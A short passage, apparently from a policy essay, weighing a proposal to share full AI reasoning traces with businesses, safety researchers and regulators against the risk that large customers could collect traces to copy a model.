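*Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* goes further and proposes giving full traces to businesses that use AI in critical applications, giving safety researchers enough data to test their methods, and letting regulators audit decision processes. The copying objection applies most strongly to sharing traces with businesses, because a large customer could collect millions of them. Regulators and researchers who want to measure fidelity need only a few hundred matched pairs of traces and summaries, which a provider could supply without revealing much.
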